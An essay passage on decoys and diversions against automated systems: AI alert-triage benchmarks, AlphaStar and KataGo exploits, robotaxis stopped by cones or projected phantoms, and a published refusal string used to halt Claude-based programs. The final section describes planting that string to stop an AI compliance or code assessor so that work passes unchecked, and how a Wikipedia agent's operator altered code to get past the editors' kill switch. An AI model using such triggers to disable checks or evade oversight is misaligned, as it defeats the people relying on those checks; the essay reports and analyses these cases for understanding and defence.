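AI triage could eliminate the alert queue, because software doesn't get tired and a company can run many copies at once. In the Prophet survey, 40% of respondents said they already used AI in their daily SOC work. Whether AI triage helps against decoys depends on how well the AI judges what it reads.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH, a test for AI systems that investigate security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including an attack, and took 1,247 of the resulting alerts. The attack produced 225 of these, nearly all from its early stage, when the intruder was scanning a website for weaknesses. The AI starts with a single alert and has to search the logs for any other information it needs before dismissing the alert or escalating it to a human.

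The team tried five common ways of organising the work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. These approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest, in which the model made at most three searches and then decided, did best. Newer models might do better, but some of the errors came from how the approaches handled evidence. In one approach, the model chose each search based on the last result. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when at least one found something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Having the model review its own work made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

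Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own system, AIDA, which divides the work among three components. The first plans the searches and commits to a verdict. The second looks for flaws in the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. The third, a separate judge, makes the decision or asks for more evidence. AIDA needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 7 of 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated about 12 harmless ones. Results were clearly worse without the judge, while the second component's contribution was too small to confirm.

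AIDA missed four of the five alerts that did not come from scanning the website, including one of the two in which the intruder gained higher privileges. Its other three misses were scanning alerts. Five alerts are too few to draw conclusions from, but an attacker would use a diversion to hide later stages of an attack, such as gaining privileges.

The base rate matters here too. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of alerts belonged to an attack, while at the NCSA only 0.01% were related to a successful one. If AIDA made errors at the same rate there, it would escalate nearly 1,200 of every 100,000 alerts, and about ten of those would be real. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues did not count failed attempts as true attacks, while ALERT-BENCH counts scanning. Analysts would much rather have 1,200 alerts than 100,000, but the security officer Axelsson describes would start ignoring alerts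 at a much lower proportion of false alarms.

AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, which would come to about $14,600 on the NCSA's busiest days. A flood of false alarms could therefore run up a large bill, and if a company caps its spending, alerts will again have to wait in a queue.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the security company Fluency Security, also divided the work among several AI agents in *CORTEX*. Using investigations from real SOCs, they compared CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools. CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent. Its F1 score for alerts that needed action, which combines how many of them a system finds with how often it is right when it flags one, was 0.78, compared with 0.66. But CORTEX took a median of 152.4 seconds per alert, while the single agent took 44.6.

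It is harder to tell how many attacks CORTEX missed, because the main results don't include a miss rate. The paper also defines its false-positive rate using wrong predictions that an alert needs no action. Taken literally, those would be missed attacks rather than false alarms.

Both evaluations used ordinary false alarms, not deliberate decoys, so the results don't show how either system would handle a flood of alerts staged to mislead it, though the designs give some hints. AIDA escalates an alert when it finds concrete evidence of malicious activity, which a good feint would provide. AIDA would then be working correctly when it passed the decoys to human analysts, who would be back to checking 100 alerts out of 1,000. CORTEX escalates an alert if any one of its checks calls for it, which also makes it easier to trigger on purpose.

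An AI may be better protected than a person against target conditioning. In the experiments, CORTEX kept no memory from one alert to the next, so it could not have learned to expect a false alarm the way the guard in Athens did. But Wei and colleagues would like future versions to keep learning from analysts' feedback. If analysts repeatedly close a certain kind of alert because an attacker has made it look harmless, the system could learn their mistake.

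Both systems only give a verdict and leave the response to people. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX can be sensitive to prompt injection, and Tsegai and colleagues warn that AIDA may decide wrongly when someone has tampered with the evidence. They recommend human review for high-impact decisions. A system that could also disconnect machines on its own would need that review even more, because planted evidence could lead it to shut off a healthy part of the network, as forged addresses could in 1998.

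## Small raids that kept a StarCraft AI's army at home

On 24 January 2019, in a game streamed live, the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz beat an AI at the strategy game StarCraft II by repeatedly sending two units to raid its base. Each time, the AI brought its whole army home. This diversion can be checked because a video game leaves a complete record of both sides' moves, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether a flood of traffic or alerts changed what a bank's staff or a security team did.

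Google's research company DeepMind built the AI, AlphaStar. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), the AI had won all ten games it played against professionals the month before. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch five times and then, after another week of training, beat MaNa five times. TLO was not playing the alien race he specialises in, but MaNa was, and he was one of its ten strongest players.

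### Why time matters in StarCraft

The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, a column by the game developer Shamus Young, explains the game's economics. A player can spend 50 units of money on either a soldier or a worker. A worker brings in 40 a minute, so choosing the soldier costs 50 immediately plus 40 in lost income every minute after that. The gains from workers compound because their income can buy more workers. A player who builds an army early is dangerous for a while but then falls behind, and one who builds only workers may lose everything to a small attack.

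The player with the larger army therefore wants to use it before the opponent catches up. The opponent wants to delay the battle, and can do so through harassment, which means sending a few fast units to attack the player's base so that the player has to deal with them.

AlphaStar's speed gave MaNa a particular reason to avoid an early battle. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counted the commands each side gave in the December games. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had at least one five-second burst of nearly 500 commands a minute or more. In games between human professionals, the peaks during combat were mostly between 200 and 350. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he found this harder to prove than many critics assumed.

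### The raids

In the January game, AlphaStar again built a massive army and sent it towards MaNa's base. MaNa flew his two units into the middle of AlphaStar's base. Young thinks they would have done some damage, but that AlphaStar could have ignored them and still crushed MaNa. Instead the whole army turned round and went home. As soon as it arrived, MaNa flew the raiders away. The army set out again, the raiders came back, and the army returned. This continued until MaNa had built a force large enough to win.

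Both players could keep building during these marches, but the delay hurt AlphaStar more, because its larger army was an advantage only if it attacked.

The raids meet all four parts of the test for a decoy threat, even though the two units MaNa sent were a real threat. The threat was small, and AlphaStar's response was far out of proportion to it. Young writes that AlphaStar could have used fewer resources by leaving a handful of units at home, putting up fixed defences, or building one or two flying units to shoot the raiders down.

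King Porus and the guard in Athens helped their opponents when they stopped responding, whereas MaNa needed AlphaStar to keep responding. It did, and wasted the game responding to small raids. If AlphaStar had started to ignore the raids, MaNa could have sent a bigger force by the same route.

After losing in December, MaNa told DeepMind he had realised "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes" and exploiting human reactions. The raids worked similarly, by exploiting the AI's reaction.

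### Why the whole army turned back

In December, AlphaStar received data on every visible unit on the map at once. DeepMind changed this before the January game, so that AlphaStar saw one screenful at a time, as a human player does, and had to move a camera to see the rest and remember whatever was off screen. Korzekwa suspected that this limit, together with a short training time, was the main reason for the loss. The January version seemed less able than the December versions to deal with events at opposite ends of the map, and less likely to split its forces. The December versions had controlled units in several places very effectively.

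Young didn't think the camera explained the loss. He said AlphaStar had tended to move its army as a single group in the earlier games too. He and Korzekwa agree on what the January version did but disagree on whether the habit was new.

DeepMind's figures also count against the camera explanation. On the company's internal rating scale, the camera version scored over 7,000, almost as high as a version without the limit and about level with the agents (trained versions of the AI) that had beaten MaNa in December. These ratings also weaken the argument that the camera version lost because it had trained too little. Korzekwa noted that it had trained for only a week, and that agents with as much training had lost 94% of their practice games to the ones that won 5–0 against MaNa. But DeepMind trained the camera version against opponents that were already strong, so it may have learned more in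 its week.

However, the ratings come from games between AlphaStar agents. An agent can have a high rating despite a serious weakness if none of its practice opponents exploits it. Korzekwa's remaining explanation was that AlphaStar had such flaws all along and MaNa found one in his sixth game. MaNa had little chance to find one earlier because DeepMind used a different agent for every game.

It is hard to know whether AlphaStar had faced this tactic in training. DeepMind mentions that some agents learned to sacrifice two flying units to disrupt the opponent's workers, so others had probably faced raids on their bases. But a defender has to deal with sacrificed raiders only once, whereas MaNa kept his alive and used them again.

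Young blames AlphaStar's inability to learn during a game. Its training had ended before the game, but its neural network had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. It could have reacted differently to the fifth raid than to the first if its training had rewarded that.

The AI's habit of moving its army as one body most directly explains why a small raid had such a large effect. An army that never splits can only ignore the raiders or abandon its attack. The camera limit may have caused or worsened this habit, and more training might have removed it. The explanations are therefore compatible, and one game isn't enough to separate their effects.

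### Training against exploiters

AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games. DeepMind then set up a league in which many agents played one another and new ones kept joining. DeepMind gave each agent its own goal, such as beating one particular competitor, so that they would not all play the same way. It hoped the league would find the strategies "least likely to go wrong", and suggested the method could help make AI safer in areas such as energy.

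Later in 2019 the team published a paper in Nature, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which describes a league with opponents built to exploit weaknesses. Some of these exploiters played only against the main agents, while others looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole. An exploiter could be a weak player in general as long as it found a flaw, because the main agents would lose to it and learn a defence.

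The resulting version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the public European ladder, with a camera view and stricter limits on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

AlphaStar's high ladder rating is limited evidence that it could handle decoys, because opponents did not know they were facing it and had little opportunity to study its habits and plan against them. Korzekwa, writing before the Nature paper came out, watched games from that summer that players believed they had played against AlphaStar. In some of them it walled itself into its own base or kept to a failing strategy. He thought these flaws resembled the one MaNa had exploited, and that the agents did not tend to learn defences against such tricks. Those games may have involved weaker versions than the final one, but the ladder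 results don't show whether the final version would still have chased MaNa's raiders.

### Opponents that win by being seen

"Distraction" can also mean that the sight of something makes a player perform worse, whether or not it looks like a threat. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers left an already trained runner unchanged and trained a new blocker against it by trial and error, rewarding the blocker only for winning. This took less than 3% as many steps as the runner's training.

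The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell and lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner, replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed reading from the start of a typical game. The table shows the share of games that each blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner can see it | Runner is masked |
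|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to exploit this runner | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner did worse against a normal blocker but almost always beat the strange one, so the strange blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw. Odd behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. But in a penalty shootout between the same kind of robots, random and limp opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so some players were easily confused.

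The blocker distracts the runner in the everyday sense, but it isn't a decoy threat. The runner doesn't mistake it for a danger and respond, and no other attack follows, because the runner's fall already decides the game. A sumo match in the same study comes closer to a decoy. The trained opponent knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it, and so lost, in 88% of games. The trick worked less well on two other victims.

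Masking is a useful way to think about the other cases. If a defender would do better without seeing the supposed decoy, the harm must come through the defender's perception. By Young's account this was true of AlphaStar, which would have been fine if it had ignored the raiders, but it was not true of the fire in Dresden. As a defence, masking has the same drawback as switching off a gallery's alarm, because it hides ordinary opponents too.

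Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against the strange blocker, and the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. A runner retrained only against this blocker could no longer deal with a normal one. Even when the researchers mixed both kinds of opponent, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48%. They then trained new blockers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The researchers took this as a sign that the retraining had given some protection against confusion.

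### Did the Go player distract the AI?

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat the program KataGo in 14 of 15 games. KataGo normally plays far better than any human. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* reported that he encircled a group of the program's stones while distracting it with moves in other corners of the board. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* also said he distracted it elsewhere. Both articles relayed a Financial Times report, so they are not independent evidence of the distraction.

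Pelrine had learned the method from a study he worked on, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, much as Gleave and colleagues had done with the robots. Their first successful opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. They added a rule against this and trained again. The new opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, but lost to human amateurs.

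Go players put stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries out possible continuations. If moves elsewhere had diverted KataGo from the ring, a longer search should have helped it a great deal. Wang and colleagues let it examine ten million positions for each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, and it still lost 72% of 50 games. More search did make the attack less successful, but because the network guides the search, the search may spend little time on a group that the network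 rates as safe.

The error also appears without a long series of manoeuvres leading up to it. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activity on a position containing a ring with its activity on one in which a single stone broke the ring, and found clear differences in a few parts of the network's later layers. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activity in those same parts, which suggests that the network evaluates the shape itself incorrectly.

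KataGo's creator, David Wu, gave a likely reason in Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is safe from capture if it encloses two "eyes", separate empty spaces that the opponent can't fill. Some apparent eyes are false. A rule of thumb for spotting them is to check who controls the points diagonally next to the eye, but this can fail when a group loops back on itself. The network has seen few such loops because they are rare, so it applies what it has learned from ordinary groups. Wu said humans make the same mistake at first but usually understand once someone explains it.

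So Pelrine mainly exploited a blind spot. MaNa's raids worked because AlphaStar overreacted to a small threat, whereas KataGo failed to react to a large one, with no false alarm beforehand. Pelrine's corner moves may have helped him keep the game going while he completed the encirclement, but there is no evidence that KataGo treated them as the real danger. Hiding those moves from KataGo, as Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker, would test this directly.

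The weakness also predated the attack. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on a Go forum, said he tested other Go programs when the weakness first came to light in about 2020 or 2021 and found that they shared it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different ring.

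The same thing happened with later versions. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at the usual search depth and 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at the greater depth. It also describes an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for nothing. The trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, but deeper search made it much less effective.

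Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence, similar to DeepMind's use of exploiters. They trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, but lost 42% of games to the last one even when it searched deeply. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched only a little and 4% when it searched eight times as much. To a human, the rings in all these attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

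One reason for the failure may be that nine rounds gave the defender too few attacks to learn from. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender, so finding them with less would allow many more rounds. Wang and colleagues had suggested that a league like AlphaStar's might produce a more robust player than ordinary self-play, though it would need more computing power. Tseng and colleagues trained only one attacker and one defender in turn, so their results don't rule this out.

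They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while someone tries to exploit it. This would address Young's complaint about AlphaStar but also expose the defender to target conditioning, like the guard in Athens.

Wu said in his interview that KataGo by then correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its developers had added many more examples. He still called the underlying problem unsolved, since there are too many rare combinations to cover.

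In summer 2026 KataGo released new networks based on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but doesn't mention rings. Tseng and colleagues had already built a transformer-based Go program to test whether the older design caused the vulnerability to ring attacks. Their program played at the level of top humans and lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attacker. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, which leave much less room for a distraction elsewhere. KataGo's new networks are stronger than that program and may do better, but nobody appears to have published a test of them against the attack.

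## Blocking robotaxis by making them stop for safety

MaNa could keep AlphaStar's army at its base because the army turned back for every raid. A driverless taxi is just as predictable. It stops when someone stands in front of it and usually stays there until they move.

The car's software uses sensors to detect what is nearby, and a planning program then decides how to drive. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) points out that this planner can drive too aggressively and cause collisions, or too cautiously and block the road with needless emergency stops. Earlier research had looked only for the aggressive errors, although people had already seen needless caution in cars from Waymo, Uber and Volvo.

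Designers accept some needless stops because hitting a person is so much worse. Suppose the software gives a probability *p* that the thing ahead is a person. Let *H* be the cost of hitting someone and *S* the cost of stopping for nothing. The car should stop whenever

$$pH > (1-p)S, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad p > \frac{S}{S+H}.$$

If hitting a person is a million times worse than stopping needlessly, a robotaxi should brake even when the chance that someone is in its path is only about one in a million. These numbers are invented, but the car would be easy to stop under any plausible ones.

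The car also stops if something covers a sensor, because it can't estimate *p* properly. It fails closed, but a stopped car still blocks traffic. By July 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 66 incidents with driverless cars in a little over a year, some of which involved blocked fire engines.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco, 2023

That month a group called Safe Street Rebel began a "Week of Cone", putting traffic cones on the hoods of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise. A car with a cone on its hood flashed its lights and stayed put until someone took the cone off. The group wanted to draw attention to a state commission's upcoming vote on letting both companies expand. It argued that the taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles and amounted to surveillance, as Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*.

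A Mission Local reporter (2023) went out with the group one night and watched it stop three cars. The group stopped about ten on its best night that week. Company staff could arrive to free a car within ten minutes. The protesters tried to pick only empty cars, but they couldn't always see through the dark windows, and a woman inside one Waymo swore at them. After that, they agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure a car was empty.

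It isn't certain why the cones worked. Mission Local said the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson told the site that this was incorrect and called the protest vandalism. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that neither company would tell NPR why a cone disables a car. The cone was a straightforward decoy threat if the car mistook it for a hazard, but if it blocked a sensor, the car was right to stop because it couldn't see well enough to drive.

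Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who had studied why driverless cars stop for ordinary objects, told NPR that developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, Wan said, the car may fail to drive normally when the road is safe. Wan's research used open-source data, so it doesn't establish how Waymo's or Cruise's cars handled cones.

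The cones disabled the cars, and nobody used the stops to do anything else. The protesters only wanted the cars to stand there looking ridiculous. Cruise said the protest had little effect on its fleet but could cause congestion. The commission later voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers around the clock.

### A passenger who could not drive away

In September 2024, a woman who gave her name as Amina V. was riding in a Waymo that had just stopped for a red light when a man walked up. In The San Francisco Standard's *Viral video captures men trapping woman in Waymo* (2024), she said he stood in front of the car to make it stop completely. He left, came back with a second man, and the two demanded her phone number.

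Her video, about a minute long, shows the men in front of the car and records her telling them to get out of the way because they were holding up traffic. She told KQED in October 2024 that the encounter lasted a few minutes, and that the car's screen showed a message saying roughly that help was coming. The car still didn't move after the men left. She pressed the support button, and the staff who answered seemed to know about the problem already. They asked if she was all right, and the car set off. She declined their offer of police help.

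The video confirms that the men blocked the car and what they wanted. Her claim that the first man meant to use the safety stop is an interpretation, though it is hard to see what else he was doing there.

Blocking the car with a person instead of a cone changes the designer's problem, because a better detector would only strengthen the case for staying stopped. The Autopian's *Creeps Block A Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside* describes the stop as broadly what an autonomous vehicle should do. A man was in the road, so *p* was practically 1. Under the formula, the car should then stay still however large *S* is, because *S* only applies to stops that turn out to be needless. This stop was necessary for the man's safety but bad for the passenger, and the formula doesn't account for harm to her.

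The case meets the four-part test for a diversion, though, as in MaNa's raids, the danger was real. The car would have hurt the man if it had driven on. He kept the car stopped by standing there, which took away the passenger's easiest way out, and he used the time to harass her. The protesters tried to avoid passengers because they only wanted to stop the car, but these men were targeting the passenger.

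Waymo told KQED that such situations were "exceedingly rare" and that it gave about 100,000 rides a week in three cities. It did not say how many incidents it knew of. It apologised to her on X, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) relays a more violent incident, which the rider, Sherman Watson, described to the San Francisco Chronicle. Watson said that one night in May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo and shattered the windscreen while Watson sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes, Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. Barmann doesn't explain what had immobilised the car, so it is unclear whether the attackers were relying on a safety stop. If they were, this is the most serious known case of a safety stop holding a passenger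 in place.

A man in Denver stopped his Toyota in front of a Waymo, put traffic cones around the robotaxi and threw eggs at it. According to the police report, quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), the cones were there "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", so the stop served a further attack, though a minor one. Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, and by late November it attributed at least 30 attacks to him. His motive is unknown. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, notes that the Toyota belongs to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo, and suggests a grudge.

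Waymo took the cars out of service to clean them. Reports disagree on whether the $2,000 Waymo mentions is the total bill or the most it paid to clean any one car. Denver's prosecutors said they didn't believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage, but officials were still looking into it in December, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

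Needless stops also do more harm as fleets grow. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos became stranded in traffic after the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Like Anderson's hurricane, this wasn't a decoy, because nobody staged it. But it shows that *S* rises when many taxis stop together, since dozens on the same road can hold up a whole district where one would only be a nuisance.

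### Projected pedestrians and stop signs

The men in San Francisco had to stand in the road themselves. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether a picture of a person would work instead. An ADAS, or advanced driver-assistance system, helps a human driver by warning, braking or steering. They used a Tesla Model X with two generations of hardware, and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car.

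On a closed road, a Tesla with its cruise control set to 18 miles an hour braked to 14 in response to a projected image of a pedestrian. In another test, the researchers hid a stop sign in a video advertisement for a fraction of a second, and the Tesla's autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A Mobileye device also gave false notifications about projected road signs. The researchers did not combine these decoys with a second attack, so they tested only the trigger and not a full diversion.

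The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which can't have detected a solid object because there wasn't one. Nassi and colleagues suspected a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on what the camera detects even when the other sensors don't confirm it. Such a policy makes the car less likely to miss a pedestrian. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100, independently of each other, a car that brakes when either detects someone will miss one in 10,000, while one that brakes only when both do will miss about one in 50. But an attacker can stop the first car by fooling just one sensor.

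The researchers' remedy, GhostBusters, leaves the braking policy alone and checks whether the camera's object is real. Four small neural networks each examine one aspect of a road sign:

- whether it is brighter than a real sign would be
- whether it is somewhere a sign belongs
- whether its surface looks right, or has bricks or leaves showing through
- whether the scene has the depth it should

A fifth network combines their outputs. In tests, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms at a setting where it rejected no real signs. Adding it to seven existing sign detectors cut the phantoms' success rate from roughly 90% to under 1% on average.

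Rejecting a real sign is the dangerous mistake, because the car would then drive past it without stopping. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, a perfect score could only show with 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than about one in 1,700. A car passes that many signs fairly quickly. The test also left out pedestrians, who are harder to check by context because they can appear anywhere.

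Nassi and colleagues told Tesla and Mobileye about their findings. They tested hardware from 2020 or earlier, so their results don't show how today's cars would react. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested pictures that look like solid obstacles from the right angle. In a driving simulator, they worked every time at close range in sunny and cloudy weather, and between 50% and 100% of the time in the evening and at night. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) used a projector to put false lane markings on a track, which targets a car's steering more than its brakes. There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using a projected phantom against a stranger's car on a public road.

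### What a blocked car could do instead

A filter for phantoms doesn't help a passenger whose car has stopped for a real person. Waymo could train its cars to discount people who stand in front of them for a long time without crossing, since many of these people are probably pranksters. But the same rule would apply to someone who has collapsed, or to a police officer directing traffic. Like the guard in Athens, the car would discount an alarm because it is usually false, and it could hit an innocent pedestrian as a result.

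The car could instead edge forward, as human drivers do. This works for a human because the person in the road can't be sure the driver will stop. Everyone knows that a robotaxi will stop, so a person can safely stay in its way unless the company lets the car push people. Reversing or driving around the person avoids that problem but needs free space, and Amina V.'s car was in traffic.

Remote staff can judge what people want, which the car can't do reliably. According to Waymo's support page, quoted by Police1, staff may watch live video from inside a car in urgent cases. They can also call the police without waiting for a passenger to ask. Neuman (2026) reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that the company disabled a car and alerted police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Stopping made sense there because the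 suspected danger was inside the car. When the attackers are outside, staff need to get the car moving, but they can't do that safely while someone is standing in front of it.

Police may be slow to reach a stopped car, and passengers in a moving one can also struggle to get help. Newser's *It's a Risk of Driverless Taxis That May Come as a Surprise*, which summarises a Washington Post report, describes a woman whose robotaxi was driving her home while a carload of men followed and catcalled her. The emergency line said it couldn't respond to a moving vehicle. She didn't know how to change the destination in the app, and the men gave up just before she arrived. Clearer instructions on rerouting would have helped her, but not Amina V., whose car couldn't move. Amina V. suggested that Waymo keep its cars away from parts of the city where people often run into the street, but that would also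 worsen service for residents.

The cars' cameras might deter attackers if someone uses the footage. Prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalising Waymos in August 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). But in Watson's case, Barmann writes that Waymo refused to hand over its video of the attack, and that the police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

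## Text that makes a safeguard block harmless requests

Until spring 2026, anyone could block a program built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, by leaving a particular line of text where the program would read it. The line was harmless, and Anthropic had published it for a good reason.

Anthropic runs classifiers, separate from Claude's own refusals, that check Claude's answers as it writes them and cut off any that seem to violate the company's policies. An answer may stop mid-sentence with no message explaining why, so developers have to make sure their software can handle this. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string that triggered the cut-off, so they could test their software without sending a request that really broke the rules.

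### A test that anyone could run

Antivirus software has something similar, the EICAR test file. It contains no malware, but scanners flag it by design, so people can check that a scanner works without handling a real virus. Several people compared Claude's string to this file, including a reader in *Blocking Claude*, a discussion on the forum Tildes.

A scanner that finds the EICAR file normally isolates that one file and carries on, whereas the string stopped Claude's whole conversation. Although it was meant for testing, outsiders could use it to stop other people's conversations.

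Outsiders could use the magic string to trigger a block because Claude receives a developer's instructions and the material it works on as a single sequence of tokens. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette lists places where an outsider's text can enter that sequence, including web forms, support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and group chats. A Claude-based tool that sorted support tickets would stop when it reached a ticket containing the string.

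The program could also stay stopped. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so an application typically stores the conversation and sends it all again with each new message. If the stored conversation contained the string, every new message triggered another cut-off. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused part before continuing, and warned that the refusals would otherwise go on. Deleting the string from the original web page did not help a program that had already read it, whereas a robotaxi can usually drive off once someone removes the cone.

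### From blog posts to a Wikipedia talk page

Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original post about the problem. By 22 January 2026, Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, had reported that Claude seemed to stop when given a link to Anthropic's documentation page and asked what it was. Moratti expected that someone could put the string in malware to prevent analysis, or use it to break programs that collect web pages for Claude.

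*Blocking Claude*, by the blogger Aphyr, describes adding the string to every page of a blog out of annoyance at spam written by language models. When asked what was on one of the pages, Claude paused the chat. This worked inconsistently, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page and ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs.

The best-documented case began in the first week of March 2026, when an account called TomWikiAssist started editing Wikipedia. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes it. After volunteers flagged its writing on 6 March, the account said it was an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) built on Claude. Wikipedia doesn't allow AI to write new articles from scratch. An editor put the string on the account's talk page, the agent stopped responding, and another editor formally blocked the account.

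The agent, TomWikiAssist, gives its side in *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on its blog. Its scheduled program read the talk page on each run, and each time the session died without an error message. The first clue was a record of policy violations, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. Removing Wikipedia from its list of tasks didn't help, presumably because the string was already in its stored history. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The agent's operator then changed the code to replace the string before it reached Claude, and cleared the history.

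Less than a week later the agent was answering questions on its talk page again. An editor posted the string a second time and nothing happened. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* says the kill switch didn't work, which is true only of this second attempt. The Wikipedian reports that the editor found evidence, in the public record of changes to the agent's code, that the operator had altered the code between the two attempts. By 12 March the agent had written in *The Interrogation* that the string no longer affected its responses. An AI's account of its own debugging is weak evidence for details such as the twelve hours, but the code changes support the main story.

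The string set off a defensive response and took up the operator's time, but it was not a full diversion, because the editors wanted the agent to stop and no second attack followed. The same was true of the protesters who put cones on robotaxis.

Using the string in malware would be more serious. Frichette lists one sighting "in the wild", in malware labelled "Vibe reversing", but doesn't say what the malware did or whether the string protected it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes other malware that includes text on forbidden subjects to provoke refusals.

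By mid-May 2026 the string had disappeared from the documentation, then titled *Streaming refusals*. Frichette added a warning that as of that month Anthropic had patched the behaviour and the string no longer worked. He doesn't say how Anthropic did it. The reader on Tildes had suggested the obvious fix of honouring the string in a developer's prompt and ignoring it in material that Claude fetches.

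### When the halted model was checking something

An attacker gains more by stopping a model that inspects other people's work than by stopping a chatbot that recommends recipes, because the work can then go through uninspected. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, describes an automated assessor that reads a design document or source code and then chooses which checks to run. If the document contains the string that triggers the safeguard, the model stops before choosing any checks. The record may look like a normal finish, and a poorly written program will treat the document as assessed.

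Frichette gives a similar example, in which a customer of a shared service forces refusals in their own sessions so that a compliance bot can't enforce the rules on them. Both examples meet all four parts of the test for a diversion. The guardrail responds to a supposed violation, the attacker supplies that violation, the response switches off the check, and the attacker breaks the rules unobserved. However, both writers describe what could happen, and neither reports an actual case.

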